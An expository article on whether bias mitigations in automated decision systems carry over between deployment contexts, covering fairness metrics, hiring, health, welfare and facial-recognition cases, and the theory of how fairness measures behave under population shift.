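# Transfer of bias mitigation between uses of automated decision systems

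## What bias mitigation is and what it means for it to transfer

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or gives a score or recommendation to someone who does. Employers use such systems to screen job applicants, and some courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will return for a hearing. These systems sometimes treat groups of people unequally. Bias mitigation is any change to the data, model, decision threshold, instructions or process that is intended to reduce this unequal treatment.

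An organisation usually tests a mitigation on one set of cases and then runs the corrected system on others. The deployment context is the setting in which a system runs: the people it assesses, the task, the place and time, the surrounding text, and the procedure staff follow. A mitigation transfers when its effect holds in a deployment context other than the one where its makers built or tested it.

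A company with many warehouses might use a program to score job applications. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) divides hiring into four stages: sourcing, screening, interviewing and selection. The program is part of screening. An application might consist of questionnaire answers, a video or the results of online games. The program gives each application a score between 0 and 1 and recommends every applicant who scores at least 0.5. Recruiters then choose whom to interview.

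Programs of this kind strongly influence decisions in practice. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied the records of pymetrics, a vendor whose models score applicants on online games. Each position drew 2,404 applications on average, and the models recommended about 58% of them. With that many applications, a recruiter is unlikely to look at applicants the models didn't recommend.

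### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

A protected group is a set of people who share an attribute on which the law forbids discrimination. In US employment, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 names race, color, religion, sex and national origin. Raghavan and colleagues describe two grounds for challenging a hiring test. Disparate treatment means that an employer explicitly treats candidates differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means that a procedure that looks neutral selects one group at a substantially lower rate (the adverse impact), whatever the employer intended.

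The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. Suppose the program recommends 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 45 of 100 from group B. The selection rates are 0.60 and 0.45. The impact ratio divides a group's selection rate by that of the group selected most often:

impact ratio for B = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

The program fails the four-fifths rule because its ratio is below 0.8. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (EEOC, 1978). The EEOC, the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, applies the rule to each job separately. A ratio below 0.8 is a first sign of discrimination. An employer can still defend the procedure by showing that it is valid and necessary for the business, and a plaintiff can respond with an alternative that would have done less harm.

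A ratio alone can mislead because chance produces gaps too. Bommasani and colleagues therefore also require statistical significance, and they test for it by dividing the difference between the two rates by the size of difference that chance would typically produce. Across both groups the program recommended 105 of 200 people, a pooled rate of 0.525, which gives:

z = (0.60 − 0.45) / √(0.525 × 0.475 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 2.12

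The conventional cut-off is 1.96, so this gap counts as significant. If there were only 20 applicants per group, with 12 and 9 recommended, the ratio would still be 0.75, but z would drop to about 0.95, and the gap could not be distinguished from chance. The Guidelines recognize that a ratio below 0.8 may not amount to adverse impact when the numbers are small. They also recognize that a ratio above 0.8 can amount to adverse impact if the difference is significant in both statistical and practical terms.

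Where the numbers are too small to be reliable, the Guidelines let agencies consider the impact that the procedure had elsewhere, provided the employer there used it in the same manner and in similar circumstances. This presupposes that evidence about impact can transfer between similar settings, but the Guidelines give no test of similarity.

In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed references to them from its hiring regulations. The EEOC plans to rescind the Guidelines, with final action on the interpretive part projected for November 2026, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Rescission would leave Title VII's disparate-impact provisions in place because they are statute. Researchers still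 use the ratio as a measure, although some critics object when vendors design their models to meet it.

### Right and wrong predictions

Selection rates don't measure whether the program was right about each applicant. Measuring that requires an outcome that the program tries to predict, here whether the applicant would do the job well. Each applicant then falls into one of four cells.

| | Would do the job well | Would not do the job well |
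|---|---|---|
| Recommended | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| Not recommended | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

The base rate is the share of a group that actually has the outcome. Suppose it is 60% in group A and 30% in group B. The 60 and 45 recommendations from before could then break down as follows, where N is the number of people in the group.

| Quantity | Formula | Group A | Group B |
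|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | TP | 48 | 24 |
| False positives | FP | 12 | 21 |
| False negatives | FN | 12 | 6 |
| True negatives | TN | 28 | 49 |
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / N | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / N | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) | 0.20 | 0.47 |
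| False positive share | FP / N | 0.12 | 0.21 |

Demographic parity holds when every group has the same rate of positive predictions. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, write this as P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) being equal for all groups a, where Ŷ is the prediction and A is the group. The program violates demographic parity because its rate of positive predictions is 0.60 for one group and 0.45 for another.

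Equalized odds holds when the groups have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. In symbols, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) is the same for all groups, both for people with the outcome (y = 1) and for people without it (y = 0). The program satisfies this exactly, because good workers have an 80% chance of a recommendation in either group and poor workers have a 30% chance.

The false discovery rate is the share of positive predictions that are wrong. The false positive share is the number of wrong positive predictions divided by the number of people in the group. The false positive share equals (1 − base rate) × false positive rate, which for group B is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. It matters most when a positive prediction is bad for the person it concerns. If the program flagged benefit claimants for a fraud investigation, the false positive share would be the chance that a member of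 the group is wrongly flagged.

The same 200 decisions therefore pass one fairness test perfectly and fail another by a legally meaningful margin. No arithmetic slip is involved. A selection rate combines the two error measures with the base rate:

selection rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

When base rates differ between groups, equal error rates generally produce unequal selection rates, so it makes little sense to ask whether a mitigation transferred without naming the fairness measure. Asiaee and Aryan prove that only some measures are preserved when base rates change.

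All of this assumes that the true outcome is known. In hiring it is only partly known, because the company never learns how the people it rejected would have performed, so vendors use a substitute. For each client, pymetrics trained a model with at least 50 current employees in the role as positive examples and random profiles from its own database as negative ones. A "positive" was therefore someone whose game results resembled those of existing staff. If earlier hiring was skewed, such a substitute can reproduce the skew, and an error rate computed from it will not reveal the problem.

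### Where a mitigation can act

Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, collected 341 publications and sorted them by the stage at which the method intervenes. Of these, 123 covered methods that change the training data, 212 covered methods that change the training procedure, and 56 covered methods that change an already trained model or its output. Some publications combined more than one type.

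Reweighting, a typical change to the data, gives some training examples more weight and others less depending on the group, as *Bias in Data-driven AI Systems* (2020) describes. Suppose the company's training file has the base rates in the table above, with 60 good workers out of 100 in group A and 30 out of 100 in group B. If each good worker from A gets a weight of 0.75 and each from B gets 1.5, the good workers in each group count as 45. Suitable weights on the other workers bring each group's total back to 100, and in the weighted data group membership no longer predicts who is good at the job. The weights depend on that file's base rates, though, and applicants elsewhere may have different rates.

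A change to the training objective works during learning. The developer minimises prediction errors plus a penalty for the gap between groups. A larger penalty produces a smaller gap but usually reduces accuracy. A change to the threshold is much simpler and comes after training. The company could lower the pass mark for group B until the program recommended 60 of that group's 100 applicants. In US hiring, separate pass marks by race or sex would conflict with the ban on disparate treatment.

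The choice of mitigation method often depends on access. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) points out that methods that change the data require the training data and methods that change the training require the model, while most methods that adjust outputs work with any model. A company that buys its screening program from a vendor may have access to neither the data nor the model.

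Language models, which produce text in response to text, allow bias mitigation in two more places. One is the prompt, which can include an anti-bias instruction not to use protected attributes. The other is the model's activations, the internal numbers from which it computes its answer. In activation editing, engineers alter these numbers while the model runs to neutralise signals of race or gender. Hort and colleagues covered only methods for tabular data, so their count includes neither method.

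Finally, an organisation can leave the software unchanged and change the procedure people follow. It might hide applicants' names from recruiters, or require a written reason whenever a recruiter turns down someone the program recommended.

Researchers have mostly tested the methods in the survey on publicly available data. Hort and colleagues warn that the results might not carry over to real-world applications.

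### What changes between test and use

Suppose the company corrects its program at one warehouse, checks the result, and installs it at the others. The most obvious change is in the population. Applicants in another town have different work histories, and the base rates in groups A and B may differ too. A recruiting drive can also change the applicant pool at the same warehouse, which is why the Guidelines allow for pools that special recruiting has made atypical. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it processes in use.

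The outcome label may change as well. One site might define a good worker by supervisors' ratings and another by whether the person stayed a year, and a correction that closed the gap in ratings might not close the gap in retention. The task may also change, for example if the company starts ranking applicants instead of passing or failing them. The Guidelines caution that evidence good enough to support a test as a pass/fail screen may be insufficient to support the same test as a ranking. If the program is a language model, the text around each application also matters. A developer may have tested an anti-bias instruction with a two-line job description, while the live system adds several pages about the company.

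Sometimes only the unit of measurement changes. When Bommasani and colleagues pooled all pymetrics applications, the selection rate was 52.5% for Black applicants and 58.3% for white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes comfortably. When they analyzed each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions. Both results describe the same recommendations, so a vendor can truthfully tell an employer that its system passes on pooled data even if it fails for that employer's job.

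The people who act on a system's output can differ from place to place even when the software and the applicants are the same. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a risk score for defendants. Its makers might guarantee that racial disparity will stay below some limit if the court uses certain thresholds. A judge who follows the score only some of the time is in effect using different thresholds, which weakens the guarantee. If the judge departs from the score more readily in some types of case than in others, the guarantee may be meaningless.

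A mitigation that does not transfer can fail in three ways, which call for different remedies. Suppose the correction brought selection rates at the first warehouse to 58% for group A and 56% for group B. At the second warehouse, the old gap may return, with rates of 60% for A and 45% for B. The gap may instead reverse, to 45% for A and 60% for B. Checking only whether B's rate rose would make this look like a success, and averaging the gap across one site where it returned and one where it reversed would give zero. Finally, the correction may harm a third group, C, whose rate falls from 55% to 40% while A and B stay at 58% and 56%. That gives C an impact ratio of 0.69, which a test comparing only A and B would miss.

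### The portability trap

An early name for the general problem is the portability trap, which Selbst and colleagues define as the failure to understand that an algorithmic solution designed for one social context may mislead or do harm in another. They trace it to computer scientists' habit of valuing reusable code, which serves them well elsewhere. Machine learning researchers also group problems by the form of the task, so predicting reoffending, loan default and poor job performance all become "classification" and seem to need the same tool. Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness researchers kept this habit by treating a fixed definition of fairness as a module that could be attached to any classifier.

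The right definition of fairness depends on the setting. In résumé screening, a false negative ends a candidate's chances, while a false positive leads to an unneeded interview. In criminal justice, a false positive can keep someone locked up. A module that equalizes one kind of error therefore suits one of these settings better than the other. If a designer accounts for the setting by building a particular court's or employer's practices into the system, the system will fit only that court or employer.

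Moving from hiring to the courts is an extreme case, but Selbst and colleagues apply the same warning to moves within a single field, such as from one court's jurisdiction to another, because local concerns about fairness may differ. They also doubt that technical methods for adapting a model to new data solve the problem, since those methods represent a new context only as a change in the statistics of inputs and outcomes. Those statistics don't include, for example, a judge's habit of overriding the score.

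Selbst and colleagues argue from examples. They did not move a corrected system and measure the gap again, so their paper gives reason to expect failures but does not show how common or large they are. The strongest form of the claim, that a system built properly for one context is not portable at all, probably goes too far for two warehouses that hire for the same job from similar towns under the same rules.

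## Documented discrimination in hiring, screening and operational decisions

Courts, regulators, researchers and reporters have documented several systems that disadvantaged a group of people, and people tried to correct some of them. The strength of the evidence varies. A researcher with access to a system's scores can establish a disparity, but a lawsuit may settle before a court decides the facts.

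### Age limits and learned preferences in hiring

iTutorGroup, three linked companies that taught English online to students in China, hired tutors in the United States. The EEOC (2022) sued the group, charging that it had programmed its recruitment software to reject older applicants automatically. The alleged cut-offs were 55 for women and 60 for men, HR Dive reported, and the agency counted more than 200 rejected applicants. One applicant gave her real birth date and received an immediate rejection. About a day later she applied again with identical information but a more recent birth date, and the company offered her an interview. She had in effect run a paired test, a comparison of two applications that differ only in a signal of age, race, gender or another attribute.

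iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000, the EEOC (2023) announced, or less than $1,825 for each rejected applicant. It denied the allegations, and the case settled without a finding. Bloomberg Government's *EEOC Settles First-of-Its-Kind AI Bias in Hiring Lawsuit* (2023) described this as the agency's first settlement over AI discrimination in hiring, although software can apply two fixed age limits without machine learning. Deleting such a rule is about as portable as a mitigation can be, because it removes the rule wherever the software runs. However, nobody could check this on new applicants because the group had already stopped hiring tutors in the US. According to HCAMag's *iTutorGroup to pay $365,000 to settle EEOC discriminatory hiring suit*, the settlement included anti-discrimination training and other measures in case it resumed hiring there.

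Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported for Reuters on an experimental Amazon program that gave job candidates between one and five stars. The report drew on five people familiar with the project, which began in 2014. The team built 500 models for particular job functions and locations and taught each to recognise some 50,000 terms from past CVs. The models learned from CVs that Amazon had received over ten years, most of them from men, so there was no single rule to delete. By 2015 the team had realised that the program did not rate candidates for software and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and marked down graduates of two all-women's colleges.

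Amazon edited the models to treat those terms as neutral, but the people who spoke to Reuters said the models might still find other discriminatory ways to sort candidates. The models also favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured", which few people would think to include in a list of gendered terms. The words that distinguish men's CVs from women's probably also vary by job, so a list made for software developers might miss most of them in a field such as warehouse management.

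Amazon had abandoned the tool by early 2017, according to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*. Besides the gender bias, Dastin reported that the program was returning results almost at random. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. The evidence is a press account from unnamed insiders. It explains why the team lost confidence in its correction, but it gives no figure for the gender gap before or after the edit, so it doesn't establish how much bias remained.

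### One vendor and hundreds of employers

The parties in *Mobley v. Workday* dispute how far evidence about a hiring tool at one employer applies to another. Workday sells personnel software that companies use to process job applications. Derek Mobley sued Workday in a federal court in California in 2023, and the case now includes still unproven allegations that its screening tools discriminate by race, sex, age and disability.

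In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin preliminarily certified the age claim as a collective action, a form of lawsuit that people with similar claims can opt into. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) noted that the bar for this step is low. Mobley only had to adequately allege that one policy affected everyone, namely the use of Workday's AI recommendations to score, sort, rank or screen applicants.

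Lin ruled again on 22 June 2026, mostly rejecting Workday's attempt to dismiss recent additions to the lawsuit. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that she let claims under California law proceed even for applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly took part in the unlawful conduct from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software can screen people out based on "proxy indicators" of disability and illness, such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the proper procedure for adding it.

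Workday calls the claims false. It says its tools make no hiring decisions and consider only job qualifications, not protected traits, and that it tests them rigorously for harm to protected groups. Ignoring protected traits does little to prevent discrimination if the rest of the application carries the same information, as it did at Amazon. For example, an employment gap can seem to be about qualifications but reflect an illness.

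Class certification would let a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone affected. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to refuse it and to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's summary of the two court filings, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), gives 9 March 2027 as the hearing date for both requests.

Much of Workday's argument is about differences between deployment contexts. More than 11,500 organisations use its software. Two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and each customer decides whether to switch a feature on and how to configure it. Recruiters at each employer then decide whom to reject. Workday adds that 112 of the employers named by the plaintiffs had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 had not, yet applicants reported the same rejections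 or silence from both groups. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the parties exchanged did not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

The court has not ruled on any of this. If Workday is right that its software works too differently from one employer to the next for a common lawsuit, the same differences limit its assurance, because a general test by the vendor could not show that the tools are harmless at every employer. Similarly, the pooled figures for pymetrics did not show failures in individual positions.

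### Changing what the algorithm predicts

Researchers who can obtain a system's scores don't have to rely on either side's allegations. US hospitals use software to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex needs extra nursing help and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used system, using the scores and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

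The hospital automatically put forward patients whose scores were above the 97th percentile. At that percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to be offered the same help.

The disparity arose because the program predicted the cost of each patient's care as a substitute for how much care the patient needed. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients who were equally ill, partly because they had less access to care. The program did not use race as an input. Its cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups, so a fairness test that compared predicted with actual costs would have found little wrong.

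Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the same data to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the model that predicted total cost and 26.7% under the model that predicted the number of active chronic conditions. This increase did not require a different threshold or a separate rule for Black patients.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on a national dataset of about 3.7 million insured patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a score that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

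Of these cases, this one comes closest to evidence of transfer. The bias appeared in two populations, and changing the outcome that the model predicted reduced it in both. But the corrected hospital model predicted chronic conditions alone, while the national one combined health with cost. Both results also came from recalculating scores on existing records, so they don't show who would have entered the programmes under the new score. One reason to test the correction again elsewhere is that a chronic condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. In an area where Black patients rarely see a doctor, a model that predicts recorded conditions would also underestimate their needs.

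### Selecting people for a welfare investigation

Rotterdam's welfare fraud model had a similar weakness in its training data. The Dutch city used the model from 2017 to 2021 to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by risk and to help choose whom to investigate. Investigators could examine a person's finances and private life, and the person could lose benefits as a result.

For *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a joint investigation by WIRED and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, Constantaras, Geiger and colleagues obtained the model and ran it. It used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, sex, language skills and caseworkers' impressions. The city had trained it on 12,707 earlier investigations. The reporters found that being female, young, a parent or not fluent in Dutch raised a person's score.

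Journalists with direct access to the model made these findings, and no court has ruled on them. The findings show who the model was more likely to flag, but not how many people in each group it flagged wrongly. Measuring that would require knowing who had broken the rules, and the city knew this only for people it had already investigated. If caseworkers had investigated some groups more readily than others, the model would have learned from that skewed sample.

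Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021, after the city's Court of Audit warned that it could produce biased outcomes. The suspension protected people from the model's scores, but it left no corrected version to study in later years or other cities. Amsterdam later tried to build a fairer model for the same purpose.

### A police threshold raised and lowered again

British police corrected a system already in national use and reversed the correction a month later. Officers who want to identify someone in an image, for example from CCTV, can search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photos. Forces run about 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the system. The algorithm scores how closely the image resembles each photo and returns the highest-scoring ones above a threshold. Raising the threshold removes false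 matches, along with some correct ones.

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested the algorithm for the government. Its *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes searches of a database of about 180,000 custody photos, using images of 401 people, mostly actors and extras. In 3,513 searches the database contained another photo of the person. In the other 3,914 it did not, so any candidate above the threshold was a false match. In the table below, the correct-match rate comes from the first kind of search and the false-match rates from the second.

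| Threshold | Correct matches, everyone | False matches, everyone | False matches, white | False matches, Asian | False matches, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Black women produced a false match 9.9% of the time, against 0.1% for white women. A false match may make a suspect of someone else in the database, usually a person of the same race and sex. At 0.90 the gap in false matches disappeared, but a gap in correct matches appeared, with the algorithm finding 98% of Asian people, 91% of white people and 87% of Black people. Neither setting gives equalized odds, though both gaps were small at 0.85.

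UK police chiefs learned of bias in their facial recognition technology in September 2024. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, draws on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces. The council ordered a higher threshold for a match, which significantly reduced the bias by race, age and gender, according to its documents. It withdrew the order the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

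That fall includes both correct and false matches, so it does not show how many useful leads the police lost. Suppose the database contains the person in 15 of every 100 searches. A threshold that returned the right person in 14 of those searches and no one in the rest would produce the 14% that the police recorded, and nearly all the lost leads would have been wrong. But CCTV images are often much worse than the laboratory's photos, so the higher threshold may also have removed many correct matches. Finding out which explanation is right would require checking which of the lost matches were correct.

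The Home Office and the council refused to tell the reporters which threshold is in use, but the Home Office claims that at the operational setting the algorithm finds a true match in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's results, the algorithm reached 99% only at thresholds of 0.80 and below, where the racial gap in false matches was large.

Even a well-chosen threshold might perform differently in live use. The national database is about a hundred times larger than the National Physical Laboratory's test database, so each search has many more chances to match a lookalike. The test database also contained equal numbers of photos from six groups, and the laboratory cautions that poorer images may require a different threshold.

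Each group's share of false candidates also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory calculated these shares at a threshold of 0.70, assuming that the people sought were not in the database. With equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women were 37% of the top-ranked false candidates. When the searches followed the pattern of police arrests, their share fell to 9% with the same algorithm. This was still well above their share of arrests, which was only about 1% of the six groups' total.

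Without the higher threshold, the main protection was human checking. A trained operator and then an investigating officer must review each match, and officers must look for other evidence before they act. In November 2026 the police inspectorate reported that some investigators did not know that matches were intelligence, not evidence, and that officers had relied too heavily on matches in a small number of cases. Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, adds that inspectors found users had submitted blurred images and images with several faces. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, according to Wilding and Boffey, though nobody knows how many people the police questioned after a false match.

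The Home Office has bought a different algorithm from Idemia. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) reports that the new algorithm can run with high accuracy at settings where tests found no significant variation between demographic groups. In it, the Home Office promises to monitor the algorithm's fairness in use, which could provide the comparison between test and live performance that the old system lacked.

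### How far cases can answer the question of transfer

A direct test of transfer would measure the gap between groups before and after the correction in each of two settings. Of these cases, only the health-care study comes close, and it changed the correction between settings. Lawyers try to establish who suffered harm and who is responsible, and a settlement can end a case before anyone measures a corrected system. The US settlement over Meta's housing advertisements was unusual in requiring outside checks on the company's correction.

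Cases are also a poor basis for estimating how often corrections fail. Experts cited by Claims Journal say there are few lawsuits partly because job applicants often don't know that an employer has used AI. Some failures therefore never come to light. Successes are easy to miss too, because a correction that works at a second employer gives nobody there a reason to sue.

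## What theory says about fairness guarantees when the population changes

Few cases include measurements from two sites, so researchers have also studied transfer mathematically. They assume that the old and new populations differ in one specified way, then prove which fairness measures keep their values. Such a proof helps an organisation only if its populations differ in that way.

### Four ways a population can change

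Suppose the warehouse company moves its screening program unchanged from an old warehouse to a new one. The new applicants could differ from the old ones in four ways.

| What changes | Usual name | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | Covariate shift | The chance that an applicant with given features would do the job well | Fewer applicants have warehouse experience |
| Base rates | Label shift | What the applications of good and poor workers look like in each group | Fewer good workers apply, but they resemble the good workers at the old warehouse |
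| Group sizes | Demographic shift | Everything within each group | More applicants belong to group B |
| The link between features and outcomes | Concept shift | Possibly the mix of applicants | Experience matters less because robots do the lifting |

Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, define covariate shift as a change that leaves P(Y | X, A) the same, and label shift as one that leaves P(X | Y, A) the same. Here X is a person's features, Y the outcome and A the person's group. According to *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026), the usual definition of concept shift fails when some kinds of people appear in only one of the two populations, because the other population has no one comparable.

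A change in group sizes weakens fairness guarantees the least. The rates within each group stay the same, so every measure that compares those rates keeps its value. The overall share of positive predictions can still change. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, give the example of a model that makes a positive prediction for 80% of one group and 40% of another. As the second group's share of the population grows from zero to 100%, the overall rate falls from 80% to 40%. They prove that the overall rate is the same for every mix of groups if and only if demographic parity holds. A company whose overall recommendation rate drops at a new site therefore can't conclude from the drop alone that it is treating either group differently than before.

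### When only base rates change

Asiaee and Aryan study label shift that may differ between groups. Their example is a disease that becomes more common in one group while its symptoms stay the same. They prove that equalized odds carries over exactly.

An unchanged program makes the same decision for the same features. If good workers from group B have the same mix of features at both warehouses, the program recommends the same share of them, so the true positive rate (TPR) stays the same. The same goes for poor workers and the false positive rate (FPR). A lower base rate changes only how many people each rate applies to.

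Demographic parity has no such protection, because the positive rate (the selection rate, when a positive prediction is a recommendation) depends on the base rate. Rearranging the earlier formula for the selection rate shows how strongly:

positive rate = FPR + base rate × (TPR − FPR)

The better a program separates good workers from poor ones, the more closely its positive rate follows the base rate.

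Suppose that at the old warehouse both groups have a base rate of 0.5, a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2. At the new warehouse, group B's base rate is 0.2, and nothing changes for group A.

| Group B | Old warehouse | New warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Positive rate | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Positive rate divided by group A's | 1.00 | 0.64 |
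| Precision | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| False positive share | 0.10 | 0.16 |

Precision is the share of positive predictions that are right. Of every 100 applicants from group B at the new warehouse, 20 would do the job well, and the program recommends 16 of them. It also recommends 16 of the other 80, so its precision for group B is 50%. The program recommended applicants from each group at the same rate at the old warehouse. It now fails the four-fifths rule, although the program itself has not changed and equalized odds still holds.

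The false positive share can rise even when fewer people are flagged. If the same figures described a program that flags benefit claimants for fraud investigations, a drop in fraud in group B would reduce the number flagged from 50 to 32 per 100 but raise the number wrongly flagged from 10 to 16. This matters for a city such as Amsterdam, which chose the false positive share as the fairness measure for its welfare model.

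Could demographic parity hold at both warehouses anyway? Asiaee and Aryan prove that it can only if

(change in A's base rate) × (TPR − FPR in A) = (change in B's base rate) × (TPR − FPR in B)

A useless program, with TPR equal to FPR in both groups, meets this condition because both sides are zero. Otherwise the changes in base rates have to balance. In the example, TPR − FPR is 0.6 in both groups, so group A's base rate would also have to fall by 0.3, which would give both groups a positive rate of 0.32. If the program separated workers only half as well in group B, with a TPR − FPR of 0.3, group A's base rate would have to fall by half as much as group B's. A recession that affected both groups equally might produce roughly balanced changes, but in general there is no reason to expect them.

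Precision stays equal across the groups only if the odds of being a good worker happen to change by the same factor in both, which follows from the formula for precision. In the example, those odds fall from 1 to 0.25 in group B but stay at 1 in group A.

Experimental results match the algebra. In Asiaee and Aryan's simulations, the equalized odds gap stayed at about 0.03 however far the base rates moved, while the demographic parity gap grew from almost zero to over 0.2. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) trained models on data where groups had equal base rates and tested them on data where those rates increasingly differed. A model trained to represent people with the same outcome alike, regardless of group, kept a small equalized odds gap (0.05 before, 0.03 after), but its demographic parity gap rose from 0.01 to 0.32. In a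 model trained for demographic parity, the demographic parity gap rose from 0.02 to 0.19.

The researchers produced the shifts by generating or deleting examples in a way that kept the distribution of features fixed within each combination of outcome and group, as the theorem assumes. The results confirm the theorem, as they were almost bound to, but don't show how often real populations meet its assumption.

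### When features change

The assumption is most plausible when the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. In hiring, the features often cause the outcome instead, since experience helps make someone a good worker.

Suppose the program recommends exactly those applicants who have warehouse experience. In both groups, 80% of experienced applicants and 20% of the others would do the job well. If half of each group has experience, the base rate is 0.5, the TPR is 0.8 and the FPR is 0.2, just as before. Now suppose that only 20 of every 100 applicants from group B at the new warehouse have experience. Of these, 16 would do the job well, and so would 16 of the other 80. The program recommends 16 of the 32 good workers, so its TPR for group B is 0.5, and its FPR is 4 out of 68, or about 0.06. For group A, the TPR is still 0.8 and the FPR is still 0.2.

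Equalized odds fails badly here, while precision is still 0.8 in both groups. When only the base rate changed, equalized odds held and precision differed between the groups. Group B's base rate fell in both cases, so a company that knows only that a base rate has fallen can't tell whether equalized odds still holds.

The feature that changes may also be one that nobody considered. An, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization*, show how this can hide a problem during testing. Imagine an equalized odds gap of zero among people who apply by computer and 0.20 among people who apply by phone. If phone applicants make up 10% of the total at the old warehouse and 90% at the new one, the overall gap goes from 0.02 to 0.18. (This assumes that phone use is equally common in both groups and among good and poor workers.)

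The remedy is to make the program satisfy equalized odds separately among phone applicants and computer applicants. An and colleagues prove that the guarantee then holds even if the proportions of the two groups change. This remedy still requires the company to know that the type of device matters and to have tested both types. If the new warehouse also accepts applications by voice message, tests at the old one provide no guarantee for people who apply that way.

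### Limits on how far a gap can grow

Before opening the new warehouse, the company may know only roughly how its applicants will differ. Chen and colleagues calculate the worst case. For two groups under label shift, their result is:

new parity gap ≤ old parity gap + m_A × |TPR − FPR in A| + m_B × |TPR − FPR in B|

The parity gap is the difference between the groups' positive rates, and m_A and m_B are the largest changes in base rate that the company thinks possible. If group A's base rate can't change and group B's can move by at most 0.3, the limit is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, which equals the gap in the worked example, where the rates were 0.50 and 0.32.

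If both base rates can move by 0.3, the limit doubles to 0.36. The gap would reach 0.36 if group A's base rate rose to 0.8 and group B's fell to 0.2, but there would be no gap if both fell to 0.2. Chen and colleagues found that the formula overstates the gap when both groups' positive rates move the same way, because it doesn't account for direction.

For covariate shift, each group adds a different amount to the old gap:

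√(r × (1 − r) × V)

r is the group's old positive rate. V is calculated from a ratio: for each combination of features, the company divides the share of the group's applicants who have it at the new site by the share at the old one. V is the variance of this ratio across the group's old applicants. In the experience example, experienced applicants go from 50% to 20% of group B, a ratio of 0.4, and the others go from 50% to 80%, a ratio of 1.6. The variance is 0.36, so the limit is √(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.36) = 0.30. Group B's positive rate falls by that much, from 0.50 to 0.20.

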